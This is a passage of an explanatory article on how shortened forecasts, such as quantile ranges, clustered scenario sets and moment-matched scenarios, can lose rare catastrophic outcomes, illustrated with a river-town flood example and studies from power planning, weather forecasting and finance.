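# How summaries of uncertain forecasts lose rare catastrophic outcomes

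## Why a shortened forecast can hide a disaster

A forecast of something uncertain, such as a flood, a power shortage or a financial crisis, often starts out as thousands of possible futures, each with a probability. Hardly anyone can act on thousands of futures, so forecasters shorten them to an average, a range, a few scenarios or a word such as "unlikely". This often discards the few improbable futures that would do most of the harm, and the people who rely on the forecast then prepare only for ordinary years. Engineers, weather forecasters and bank regulators have all had to deal with this problem. It now also arises with AI systems that make forecasts or advise the people who supervise them.

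A forecaster for a river town might run a computer model 1,000 times and get 1,000 equally likely flood seasons. In 990 of them, floods cost the town 1 million dollars, but in the other 10 a levee breaks and the cost is 500 million dollars.

Each season is a *scenario*, meaning one concrete future, with or without a probability attached. Here each has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The 1,000 seasons and their probabilities form the *predictive distribution*, the full set of outcomes the forecast allows. The 990 seasons without a disaster are its *bulk*, the ordinary outcomes that hold most of the probability. The 10 disasters are its *tail*, the improbable outcomes at the far end, which here are very harmful.

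### Five correct summaries of the same floods

If the forecaster sorts the seasons by cost, the middle one costs 1 million, which is the median. A more careful forecaster would add a 5 to 95 per cent range, which runs between two quantiles. A *quantile* is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2018) defines it more exactly as the smallest value at which the cumulative probability reaches the stated level. In the flood seasons, the cumulative probability is already 99 per cent at a cost of 1 million, so the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles are both 1 million and the range runs from 1 million to 1 million. Even the 99 per cent quantile is 1 million, and the quantile jumps to 500 million only above that level.

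The mean is (990 × 1 + 10 × 500) / 1,000, or 5.99 million, and about 83 per cent of it comes from the ten disasters. A reader could not tell this from the mean alone, because a town that lost 5.99 million every season would have the same mean. Whether that matters depends on who is deciding. Fairbrother and colleagues point out that minimising the average loss suits a decision that will be repeated many times, where single large losses do not matter in the long run. An insurer covering hundreds of such towns on different rivers could reasonably work from 5.99 million, but the town has only one river, and one bad season could bankrupt it.

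Two other summaries measure the tail directly. The *exceedance probability* is the probability that the outcome is worse than a given threshold. Ten of the 1,000 flood seasons cost more than 100 million, so the exceedance probability for that threshold is 1 per cent. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst given percentage of futures. The worst 5 per cent of the flood seasons are the ten disasters and forty ordinary seasons, and their average cost is (10 × 500 + 40 × 1) / 50, or 100.8 million.

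That last calculation has a trap in it. Many texts define expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the quantile, and *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) does so too, but for continuous distributions, in which no two outcomes tie. In the flood example 990 seasons tie at exactly the 95 per cent quantile. Every season is therefore "at or above" it, and the short definition returns the plain mean, 5.99 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, settled on a definition that transcribes the phrase "average loss in the worst 100α% cases" literally and counts only as much of the tied group as the stated share has room for. Written for a loss L, a share α and the quantile q at level 1 − α, it is

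ES = [ E(L × 1{L ≥ q}) − q × (P(L ≥ q) − α) ] / α

where 1{L ≥ q} equals 1 when the loss is at least q and 0 otherwise. With the town's numbers this gives (5.99 − 1 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 100.8 million.

We can compare the town with two others, one whose levee never breaks and one where each of the same ten seasons costs 5 billion.

| Summary (costs in millions) | No disasters | Ten seasons at 500 | Ten seasons at 5,000 |
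|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 95 per cent range | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 5.99 | 50.99 |
| Probability of a cost above 100 | 0 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 per cent | 1 | 100.8 | 1,000.8 |

Every number in the table is correct, but a reader who has only the median and the range cannot tell the three towns apart. Acerbi and Tasche made the same complaint about value-at-risk, the bankers' name for a quantile of losses, because it takes no account of how severe the damage is. Bank regulators have since adopted the alternative they favoured, expected shortfall, as the official measure behind minimum capital requirements. But expected shortfall is still a summary. No season in the simulation costs 100.8 million, and the figure depends heavily on the share of worst seasons chosen. For the worst 1 per cent, it is 500 million.

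### Why forecasters shorten at all

A forecaster might therefore prefer to hand over all 1,000 seasons, but one obstacle is computing time. Planners often feed scenarios into an optimisation model, a program that searches for the decision with the lowest cost across all of them, and every added scenario makes the search longer. The problem is worst when planners must make yes-or-no choices now and adjust later, such as when they decide which power stations to start before tomorrow's wind is known. In these cases, solution time grows exponentially with the number of scenarios, according to Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026) in *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*. *S3TS* (2026), which presents a method for planning over many successive stages, likewise describes using every sampled scenario as computationally prohibitive.

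The usual method is *scenario reduction*, which replaces many weighted scenarios with a few that are meant to approximate them. Each one kept, called a *representative scenario*, stands for a group of futures and carries their combined probability. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) keeps only five scenarios of water demand and electricity prices, but acknowledges that an accurate tail may matter more than a close match to the whole distribution when risk drives the decision. Such large reductions can work well. On a test network of 300 nodes, Werner and colleagues reduced 1,000 wind scenarios to five with their best method, and the resulting decision cost only about 0.4 per cent more than the one based on all 1,000. But they judged the decision by average cost, in which a rare blackout counts only in proportion to its probability.

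The other obstacle is forecasters' limited attention. The British Met Office runs weather ensembles, sets of parallel simulations from slightly different starting points, with only 18 members each. Even so, forecasters on strict deadlines rarely have time to look at the members one by one, as Gainford, Frame and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecasts*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) sorts its own, larger ensemble into at most six groups of similar members and shows each group through one typical member, according to ECMWF's *ENS cluster products*. *Clustering*, a page of ECMWF's user guide, describes the practice as a compromise between condensing the output and "losing possibly important information".

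Institutions also have limited attention. The United Nations secretariat produced 1,100 reports in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres told member states that many of them "are not widely read", according to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). Few of those reports are forecasts, but a forecast sent to a ministry or a board also competes with many other documents for readers' time.

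### Three places where a rare outcome can vanish

Between the simulation and the decision, the ten flood disasters can drop out in the model, in the summary or in the reader's mind.

The model may never have produced the disaster. A forecast built only from past records gives zero probability to anything worse than the worst event on record, which is why Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, rejected such a forecast as a baseline for judging predictions of record-breaking weather. A simulation can also miss the disaster because it is too small. If the town's forecaster had simulated 50 seasons instead of 1,000, the chance of seeing no disaster would have been 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent.

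Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss against real weather in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*. They compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with 7,424 members generated by an AI weather model, both started from the observed conditions of that summer. The small ensemble failed to cover 5.8 per cent of the observed land temperatures, and the huge one failed to cover 0.6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a bigger ensemble will cover a wider range even if its forecasts are poor, so it matters that the two had comparable forecasting skill.

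A good part of the 5.8 per cent miss rate probably came from running too few simulations. If the real temperature behaves like one more member of the ensemble, it is equally likely to take any of 51 ranks, so even a flawless ensemble of 50 would miss 2 per cent of the time on the hot side alone, or 4 per cent counting both sides. A flawless ensemble of 7,424 would miss less than 0.03 per cent of the time, so most of the remaining 0.6 per cent probably has some other cause, and running more members of the same kind would not remove it.

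Shortening a forecast can remove a disaster that the full forecast contained, as the median does to the town's ten bad seasons. Averaging weather maps has the same effect. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* cautions that individual members may contain a noteworthy development even where the ensemble average shows only a weak feature. Selecting scenarios can lose just as much. In *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework*, Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 400 scenarios for a small wind-and-battery operator trading on the electricity market and cut them to 20 with each of five standard methods that group scenarios by statistical similarity. None of the methods kept any of the 19 scenarios that lay beyond the 95 per cent quantile of cost. The resulting decisions were only 1.4 to 2.7 per cent worse than the best available, on a measure that included expected shortfall,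 so losing the tail is not always expensive. The worst outcomes in this case were bad trading days, but if they had been bankruptcies, the operator could not have found that out from the reduced sets.

A set of quantiles can fail in the same way. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a model trained to output the quantiles from 10 to 90 per cent cannot reliably estimate the 1st or 99th percentile. For the town, all nine of those quantiles would be 1 million. Summarising each period separately also loses information. Suppose the town's reserve fund can pay for one levee break but not for two in a row. If the chance of a break is 1 per cent in each season, the chance of breaks in two successive seasons is 1 in 10,000 if the seasons are independent, but 1 in 100 if a break in one season always brings another in the next. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove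 that, for continuous outcomes, separate distributions for each period do not determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path. A forecaster can estimate that probability from simulated paths by counting those in which the event happens.

Readers can also ignore a disaster that both the model and the summary include. The town's council receives a page stating a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 million and plans as if the chance were zero, or nobody opens the page. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorted extreme surprises in a related way, into events unknown to everyone, events that other people knew about, and events that people thought too improbable to occur. Aven's categories depend on who knew what, but sorting by where the disaster was lost is more useful for repairs because it identifies the step that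 someone has to change. The cases that follow, from winter planning on the Texas grid to AI forecasters, are sorted by place, though some involve more than one.

These problems need different repairs. If the model misses the disaster, it needs more simulations, other data or wider assumptions, because no statistic can show a flood that the simulation never produced. If the summary leaves the disaster out, more simulations won't help. With 100,000 seasons in the same proportions, the town's 5 to 95 per cent range would still be 1 million to 1 million. The summary needs a different statistic or a different rule for choosing scenarios. If the reader overlooks the disaster, the forecaster can change the wording or layout, or the reader can be required to respond to what the page contains.

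It is not always clear whether the model or the summary of its forecasts needs fixing, and weather researchers currently disagree about one such case. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models underestimated how often and by how much new weather records would fall, and concluded that such models have a structural weakness beyond the range of their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues attribute much of the underestimate to averaging, because each AI model in that test produced a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes a single forecast towards the average of the possible futures, which flattens the peaks. They tested, on the weather of 2022, four AI systems that produce ensembles of forecasts. For heat and cold records, these systems beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at almost every lead time and for nearly every margin by which the record fell. Part of the advantage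 on heat arose because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the lead times longer, so a weakness in the models themselves remains more plausible there.

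## Grouping many futures into a few by clustering

Scenario reduction usually relies on clustering, which means sorting items into groups by similarity. *KKT Atlas* (2026), which proposes a newer approach, describes these older methods as distribution-based, meaning that they aim for a short list of scenarios that stays close to the original distribution. Whether a rare disaster reaches that list depends on how probable it is, how far it lies from the other futures and how many scenarios the forecaster keeps.

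### The cost of moving probability

"Close" needs a definition, and the usual choice is the *Wasserstein distance*. Think of each scenario's probability as a heap of sand. Dropping a scenario means carrying its heap to a scenario that stays on the list, and the work is the size of the heap times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least total work that turns the full distribution into the shorter one. Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, write it as

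d = [ min Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ × ‖xᵢ − zⱼ‖^l ]^(1/l)

where πᵢⱼ is the probability carried from the original scenario xᵢ to the kept scenario zⱼ. The minimum runs over every plan that empties all the old heaps and fills all the new ones. The exponent l is 1 for plain distance and 2 for squared distance.

The river town's forecaster could keep only a single season, costing 1 million dollars. The 1 per cent probability of a 500 million dollar season must then be moved a distance of 499 million dollars. With plain distance, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 × 499, or 4.99 million. Squared distance penalises dropping a remote outcome much more heavily, giving √(0.01 × 499²), or 49.9 million.

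Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, proved that once the forecaster has chosen which scenarios to keep, the best probabilities come from adding each dropped scenario's whole probability to that of the nearest kept one. *S3TS* still uses this rule in 2026. Choosing which m of the n scenarios to keep is the hard part, because there are about 8 trillion ways to pick 5 from 1,000.

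The representatives can also lie anywhere, not just at original scenarios. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues show that the problem then becomes standard *k-means* clustering if distances are squared, where each representative is the mean of its group, or *k-medians* if they are not, where each is the median. *Scenario Reduction with Guarantees for Stochastic Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Cordiano and De Schutter, 2024) notes that the mean and median are weighted if the scenarios have unequal probabilities. *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* (Sangadiev, Gonzalez-Castellanos and Pozo, 2022) reports that, among methods that divide scenarios directly into a fixed number of groups, k-means is the most widely used in power-system studies.

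### A greedy shortcut

No known algorithm finds the best set quickly in every large case, so practitioners use shortcuts. Dupačová and colleagues proposed two that choose the set one step at a time. Forward selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever scenario brings it closest to the full distribution, until the set is large enough. It never removes a scenario once added. Backward reduction starts with every scenario and, in its simplest version, deletes the one with the smallest product of probability and distance to its nearest neighbour.

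Multiplying probability by distance can remove a disaster. A disaster with probability 0.001 and a nearest neighbour at distance 10 scores 0.01, while an ordinary scenario with probability 0.1 and a nearest neighbour at distance 0.2 scores 0.02, so the disaster is deleted first. If all the scenarios start out equally probable, the disaster survives the early rounds because it is far from the rest. But each deletion adds probability to a surviving neighbour, so the ordinary scenarios' scores grow while the disaster's barely changes, and it can eventually become the lowest.

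Dupačová and colleagues tried both shortcuts on 729 equally probable paths of electricity demand over one week. They measured each reduced set's Wasserstein distance from the full set and compared it with that of the best single scenario. The distance was about 10 per cent of the single scenario's when they dropped half the paths, and about 50 per cent when they kept ten. These are good results for the bulk of the distribution, but the test could hardly have shown whether the shortcuts lose rare disasters, because every path had the same probability and the way they built the paths capped how far demand could stray from its average.

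Forward selection can also do much worse than the best possible choice. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues constructed an example with four tight groups of scenarios at the points of a compass and a single scenario in the centre, where the task is to keep four. The best choice is one scenario from each group, but forward selection picks the central scenario first because it has the smallest average distance to all the others. That leaves three picks for four groups, so one group gets no representative. With 100 scenarios in each group and plain distance, the error is about 100 times the minimum, and it grows with the number of scenarios in each group. Forward selection therefore has no constant-factor guarantee, because its error can exceed any fixed multiple of the minimum.

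Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues give other algorithms that do have such a guarantee. But that guarantee covers only the Wasserstein distance, and even the list with the smallest possible Wasserstein distance can leave out a disaster.

### When a rare outcome keeps its own representative

The town's 1,000 seasons are an unusually easy case because the 990 ordinary seasons are identical. One representative describes them all exactly, which leaves a second for the disaster. In most forecasts the ordinary outcomes differ from one another, so describing them well takes more representatives and may leave none for the disaster.

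Suppose that with probability 1 − p the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With probability p it is a disaster at D standard deviations. Two k-means representatives can divide this up in two sensible ways:

- One representative sits on the disaster and the other at 0. The disaster then costs nothing, and the bulk costs its full variance, about 1.
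- The representatives split the bulk and sit at the means of its two halves, about −0.8 and 0.8. This lowers the cost of the bulk to 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. The disaster joins the upper half at a cost of about p(D − 0.8)².

Splitting the bulk saves 0.64, so the disaster keeps its own representative only if absorbing it would cost more than that:

p(D − 0.8)² > 0.64, or D > 0.8 + 0.8/√p

For a disaster with probability 0.001 the threshold is about 26 standard deviations. Anything nearer disappears into the upper half of the bulk.

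More representatives lower the threshold, because each further split of the bulk reduces the error less. On a normal bulk, k-means leaves a mean squared error of about 0.117 with four representatives and about 0.080 with five, so giving up the fifth adds less than 0.04. With five, the outermost representative sits at about 1.7, and the rare outcome gets its own representative when p(D − 1.7)² > 0.0375. For p = 0.001, the threshold falls to about 8.

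With k-medians, the disaster must be much farther away to get its own representative. Two representatives that split the bulk sit at about −0.67 and 0.67 and reduce the average distance by about 0.325, from 0.80 to 0.47. Leaving the disaster without its own representative adds only p(D − 0.67) to the average, because k-medians does not square distances. The disaster therefore gets one only if D exceeds 0.67 + 0.325/p, which is about 325 for p = 0.001. This means that p × D, the amount by which the disaster shifts the overall mean, must reach about a third of the bulk's standard deviation.

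| Method | Threshold for p = 0.001 | Threshold for p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, two representatives | 26 | 9 |
| k-means, five representatives | 8 | 4 |
| k-medians, two representatives | 325 | 33 |
| k-medians, five representatives | 48 | 6 |

The thresholds are approximate and are measured in standard deviations of the bulk. Clustering deletes the moderately distant part of the tail but keeps very distant disasters. How harmful the loss is depends on what the distance measures.

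If the town's forecaster clusters the seasons by cost, the disaster lies 499 million from the ordinary seasons. K-means with two representatives will keep it as long as the ordinary costs have a standard deviation below about 55 million. But forecasters often cluster the inputs before anyone has worked out the costs. Suppose the levee breaks when the river stands 3 standard deviations above its usual height, and this happens in the same ten seasons. The disaster is then only 3 standard deviations away, which is below every threshold in the table. With two representatives, k-means would put the high-water scenario at about 0.9 standard deviations, and with five it would put the highest at about 2. The levee holds in all of these scenarios, so the expected loss from levee breaks falls from 5 million to zero.

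Weather forecasters must also choose what to measure. ECMWF groups the members of its ensemble by how the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, changes over time. It first compresses these patterns into a few components that explain at least 80 per cent of the ensemble's variance. A member that predicts extreme rain over one valley but has a typical pressure pattern would probably be grouped with typical members.

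### What an absorbed disaster leaves behind

A k-means representative is the mean of its group, so absorbing a disaster moves it slightly outwards, and the reduced set keeps the overall mean of the outcomes exactly. A k-medians representative hardly moves. With p = 0.001 and two representatives, absorbing the disaster shifts the upper one by less than 0.002 standard deviations, no matter how far away the disaster is. If planners instead use the *medoid*, the real scenario closest to the rest of its group, it also hardly moves. Sangadiev and colleagues report evidence that medoids capture variability better than means in investment problems, but the medoid of a group containing one disaster is an ordinary scenario.

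Keeping the mean outcome does not keep the mean loss. Many losses are convex, meaning that each further step in the harmful direction adds at least as much damage as the step before. For a convex loss L, Jensen's inequality states that the loss at the average outcome is at most the average of the losses. If group j has probability qⱼ and mean cⱼ, then

L(cⱼ) ≤ E[ L(X) | X in group j ]

Multiplying each side by qⱼ and adding up the groups gives

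Σⱼ qⱼ L(cⱼ) ≤ E[ L(X) ]

A reduced set of cluster means therefore never overstates the expected value of a convex loss. It gives the exact value only if the loss is linear across each group, so in practice it usually understates it. Suppose damage is zero up to a height of 3 standard deviations and rises by 100 million for each standard deviation above that, and a disaster with probability 0.001 lies at 10. The expected damage is about 0.74 million, nearly all of it from the disaster. With two k-means clusters, the disaster is averaged into one of them, both cluster means are below 1, and the estimated damage is zero.

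Zhang, Sharifnia and Tindemans (2025), in *Feedback Enhancement of Time Series Aggregation for Power System Expansion Planning*, apply this argument to the choice of new wind farms and power lines. If operating costs are convex and the constraints linear, a plan never looks more expensive to run on cluster means than on the full set of days. When they grouped 365 days of Dutch demand and wind into 20 or 40 representative days, a small fraction of the days accounted for a disproportionate share of the error. Adding representatives did not remove the imbalance. (Many planners add extreme days by hand for this reason.)

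Zhang and colleagues also derive a check for a plan chosen from the cluster means. The planner runs that plan through the full year to find how much the means understated its cost. The plan's cost can exceed that of the best possible plan by at most this amount. Evaluating one plan on every day takes far less computation than searching for the best plan using every day, so a planner can often run this check even when the full search is impractical.

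Jensen's inequality does not apply to a loss that jumps and then levels off. For example, a broken levee might cost 500 million however high the water rises. If a group's mean water level is just above the breaking point, the reduced set assigns the full loss to every member of the group, including those in which the levee held, and so overstates the loss. The error can go either way, depending on where the group means fall.

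Cordiano and De Schutter study controllers that must keep a system within safe limits with a stated probability. They warn that a controller designed on the reduced set of scenarios may break those limits more often than it should. To prevent this, they tighten the limits for each representative by as much as any member of its group can deviate from it. A group that includes a disaster far from its representative then needs a very wide margin. If the group is also more probable than the permitted failure rate, the controller has to withstand the disaster, even if the disaster alone is rare enough to ignore at that rate. The method is therefore safe, but it can make the controller more cautious than the permitted failure rate requires.

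### Scenarios with many dimensions

The survival thresholds concern a single quantity, but a week of hourly electricity demand is a list of 168 numbers. Clustering has less to work with in such cases. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues considered n equally probable scenarios that all lie within a distance of 1 from some centre, and asked how much error the best m representatives might leave. The answer is at most

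√((n − m)/(n − 1))

For 100 scenarios cut to 5, this is √(95/99), or about 0.98. A single representative at the centre already guarantees an error of at most 1, so in the worst case the other four barely reduce the error. With squared distance, this worst case can occur if there are at least n − 1 dimensions. All the scenarios are then equally far from one another, so no two are similar enough to be worth grouping.

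Even random scenarios approach this arrangement as the number of dimensions grows. Independent draws from a high-dimensional normal distribution tend to lie at nearly the same distance from the centre and in nearly perpendicular directions, so they are nearly equidistant from one another. In simulations with 100 random scenarios, the error moved towards the bound as Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 25 to 100.

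Real scenarios are usually easier to reduce than equidistant ones, because one hour's demand resembles the next. In the test by Dupačová and colleagues, keeping five of the 729 demand paths left about 58 per cent of the distance that remained with the best single path. If the paths had been equidistant, keeping five would have left more than 99 per cent. The bound is a reason to measure the error of a reduced set before trusting it, but it does not imply that every reduction fails.

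A clustering method that uses only total distance is also unlikely to give a week with one extreme hour its own representative. Suppose the value in each of a week's 168 hours varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical week then lies √168, or about 13.0, from the average week. A week that is typical except for one hour at 5 standard deviations lies √(167 + 25), or about 13.9, away. That hour might cause a blackout, but it makes the week only 7 per cent more distant, and about one ordinary week in ten is farther away.

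### Which distance to minimise

The Wasserstein distance is still a better choice than some of the alternatives. Hochreiter and Pflug (2006), in *Financial scenario generation for stochastic multi-stage decision processes as facility location problems*, used five points to approximate a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the normal. Minimising the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative probability curves, gave each point a probability of 0.2 and put the outermost points at −1.89 and 1.89. Minimising the Wasserstein distance moved the outermost points to −4.58 and 4.58, with a probability of about 0.045 each. A third version, which stretched the tails before the minimisation and reversed the stretch afterwards, moved them only a little farther out, to 4.82.

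The choice of distance measure therefore more than doubled how far the five points extend, but they still stop well short of the tail. The original distribution has about a 2.2 per cent probability of exceeding the outer point, 4.58, and its 1-in-1,000 outcome on the upper side is about 22. The outer point is the median of the worst group, whose mean is roughly 6.5, so even the group's average outcome is more extreme than the point representing it.

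Hochreiter and Pflug justify using the Wasserstein distance with a bound on the error in expected loss. If the loss never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the outcome, the reduced set misstates the expected loss of any decision by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. This bound is reassuring for smooth losses but close to useless for the levee. If damage jumps by 500 million within a tenth of a standard deviation of river height, L is 5,000 million per standard deviation. A Wasserstein distance of only 0.01 then allows an error of 50 million, which is ten times the town's expected loss from levee breaks.

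*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) compared three ways of choosing the five scenarios for a German water supplier: minimising the Wasserstein distance, minimising a related measure called the energy distance, and picking at random. Random picking was "surprisingly competitive" on the tails, though these were wide, covering the outer fifth of the distribution on each side. One likely reason is that methods which fit the whole distribution draw their representatives towards the middle of each group, while a random pick can land anywhere. Random picking still doesn't protect against rare disasters, since five random picks include a 1-in-1,000 scenario only about once in 200 attempts.

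Kley-Holsteg then varied the weight on extreme costs when optimising the pump schedule. Replacing average cost entirely with expected shortfall changed the results only slightly. Kley-Holsteg lists several possible reasons, including that strict reliability requirements left little room to change the schedule and that the scenario reduction was not designed to preserve extreme events. An optimiser can only guard against bad outcomes that are still among the five scenarios.

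## Matching the mean, variance and higher moments

Clustering is meant to keep the shortened forecast close to the original, usually by making the Wasserstein distance between them small. With *moment matching*, the planner instead picks a few statistics of the original forecast and looks for a small set of scenarios with the same statistics, wherever those scenarios lie.

A *moment* is the average of a power of the outcome, such as its square or cube. The first four moments fix the mean, the variance and two measures of shape. For an outcome X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the measures of shape are

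skewness S = E[(X − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis K = E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and usually positive if the upper tail is longer. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and usually higher for distributions with heavier tails.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to rare, distant outcomes because it uses fourth powers. Adding a disaster with probability 0.001 at 10 standard deviations to the normal bulk from the clustering example raises the variance only from 1 to 1.1, but it raises the kurtosis from 3 to 10.7. A planner who matches kurtosis therefore keeps some information about the disaster, if it was in the data.

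### Building a matched set

Høyland and Wallace (2001), in *Generating scenario trees for multi-stage decision problems*, treated the task as an optimisation problem. The planner fixes the number of scenarios, and a program adjusts their values x and probabilities p until their statistics are as close as possible to the targets. If the measure of closeness is a weighted squared error, the program minimises

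Σᵢ wᵢ [ fᵢ(x, p) − tᵢ ]²

where fᵢ is a statistic of the scenario set, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its weight. Users can choose any statistics they find relevant. The targets may even contradict one another, since the program only looks for the smallest total error. According to Hochreiter and Pflug, Høyland and Wallace suggested asking an expert for seven quantiles and calculating the targets from those. Their targets included a worst-case factor as well as the four moments.

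The faster methods that followed match only moments and correlations. The best known comes from Høyland, Kaut and Wallace (2003), in *A Heuristic for Moment-Matching Scenario Generation*, and works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from a normal distribution for each variable.
2. Transform each sample with a cubic polynomial, a + bx + cx² + dx³, choosing the coefficients so that the sample has the four target moments.
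3. Combine the variables so that they have the target correlations.
4. Repeat the corrections until the moments and correlations are all close enough.

On a Pentium III computer, this produced 1,000 scenarios for 12 variables in 16 seconds.

Later methods calculate the scenarios from a formula instead of searching for them. Ponomareva, Roman and Date (2014), in *An algorithm for moment-matching scenario generation with application to financial portfolio optimization*, generated 5,043 scenarios in 0.088 seconds, but their method matches only the average skewness and average kurtosis across the variables. A newer formula matches the skewness and kurtosis of every variable and needs only 2n + 1 scenarios for n variables, so a portfolio of 20 shares needs 41.

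Speed matters to planners who need a new set of scenarios at every decision date. They also have to supply few inputs. For 20 shares, they need 270 numbers, made up of 80 moments (four for each share) and 190 correlations between pairs of shares. Ponomareva and colleagues add that planners can take these numbers from past data, predictions or specialist knowledge, and need not assume a particular family of distributions for the outcomes. Contreras (2026), in *Feasible closed form moment matching for scenario generation through covariance rotations*, considers it common for planners to trust only a few moments.

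The formulas often fail by giving some scenarios a negative probability. In one of Contreras's examples, with two correlated shares, the outer scenarios received a total probability of 1.22, which left −0.22 for the central one. Contreras found that rotating the directions along which the outer scenarios lie can fix this without changing any target moment. In 207 sets of real and simulated share returns, the standard version of the newer formula gave valid probabilities in 10 cases and the rotated version in all 207. But the rotation also moves the scenarios, so statistics outside the target list change, and decisions based on the scenarios may change too. Contreras did not test how good those decisions were.

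### Four distributions with the same four moments

Hochreiter and Pflug showed how different two matched distributions can be. They listed four distributions that all have, up to rounding, mean 0, variance 2, skewness 0 and kurtosis 1.8:

| Distribution | Largest value | Probability above 3 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −2.45 and 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −1.24 and 1.24 | No limit | 0.2 per cent | −0.50 |
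| Five equally likely points: −2.04, −0.92, 0, 0.92, 2.04 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Five points: −3.5 and 3.5 (1.3 per cent each), −1.4 and 1.4 (42.9 per cent each), 0 (11.6 per cent) | 3.5 | 1.3 per cent | −1.4 |

Suppose a levee breaks when the water rises above 3. It never breaks under the uniform distribution, but under the last distribution it breaks in 1.3 per cent of seasons, or about once in 77 years. If the last distribution were the true forecast, a planner could replace it with the five equally likely points and match all four moments, but the replacement would include no floods.

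The last column gives the answers to an ordering problem that Hochreiter and Pflug solved for each distribution. A seller must order stock before knowing the demand. X is demand relative to its average, so a negative order means ordering less than average demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs 1 and each unsold unit costs 1.3. Ordering slightly more saves 1 if demand turns out higher than the order and costs 1.3 if it does not. The best order is therefore the smallest a for which

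P(X ≤ a) ≥ 1 / (1 + 1.3) ≈ 0.435

This is a quantile near the middle of the distribution, and even there the four moments do not determine the answer.

If demand is really uniform, ordering −0.50 or 0 instead of −0.32 raises the expected cost by less than 2 per cent, but ordering −1.4 raises it by about 20 per cent. The −1.4 order is also sensitive to small changes in cost. In the last distribution, the cumulative probability at −1.4 is 0.442, just above the required 0.435, and if an unsold unit cost 1.25 instead of 1.3, the best order would jump to 0. The levee is a harder case, because whether it can break at all depends on which matched distribution the planner uses.

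### How much probability the moments leave open

Cantelli's inequality gives the exact limit when a planner knows only the mean and variance. Consider the probability that X is at least k standard deviations above its mean. Whenever that happens, and for any u ≥ 0, (X − μ + u)² is at least (kσ + u)². The probability can therefore be no larger than the average of the first expression divided by the second:

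P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ/k, which gives

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

The probability of an outcome at least ten standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A distribution with probability 1/101 at μ + 10σ and 100/101 at μ − σ/10 reaches this limit. A fair coin toss between μ − σ and μ + σ has the same mean and variance but no chance of such an outcome. Mixtures of these two distributions also have that mean and variance, and they can give the outcome any probability between 0 and 1/101. For a normal distribution, the probability is about 1 in 10²³.

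Skewness and kurtosis narrow this range. If the skewness is zero, the same argument with the square of a quadratic gives, for k above 1,

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / [ 1 + k² + (k² − 1)² / (K − 1) ]

With a normal distribution's kurtosis of 3, the limit at ten standard deviations falls from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 5,000. That is a large improvement, but a 1-in-5,000 disaster can still matter a great deal. Two sets of only three scenarios show how wide the remaining gap is:

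| Set | Scenarios | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without a disaster | −1.73, 0, 1.73 | 16.7, 66.7 and 16.7 per cent |
| With a disaster | −1.10, 0.89, 10 | 45.02, 54.96 and 0.02 per cent |

Up to rounding, both have the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of a standard normal distribution.

A set of scenarios with matching moments can even put the rare outcome on the wrong side of the distribution. The normal bulk with a 1-in-1,000 disaster at +10 has a mean of 0.01, a variance of 1.1, a skewness of 0.84 and a kurtosis of 10.7. Three scenarios at −10.5, −0.44 and 2.2, with probabilities of about 0.07, 82.6 and 17.3 per cent, have the same four statistics. If high values are the harmful ones, the worst scenario in this set is only 2.2, and the extreme scenario at −10.5 is an unusually good year. An algorithm that starts from a normal sample and transforms it smoothly is unlikely to produce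 such a set, but a planner who checked only the four moments would have no reason to reject it.

### When matched sets keep the tail

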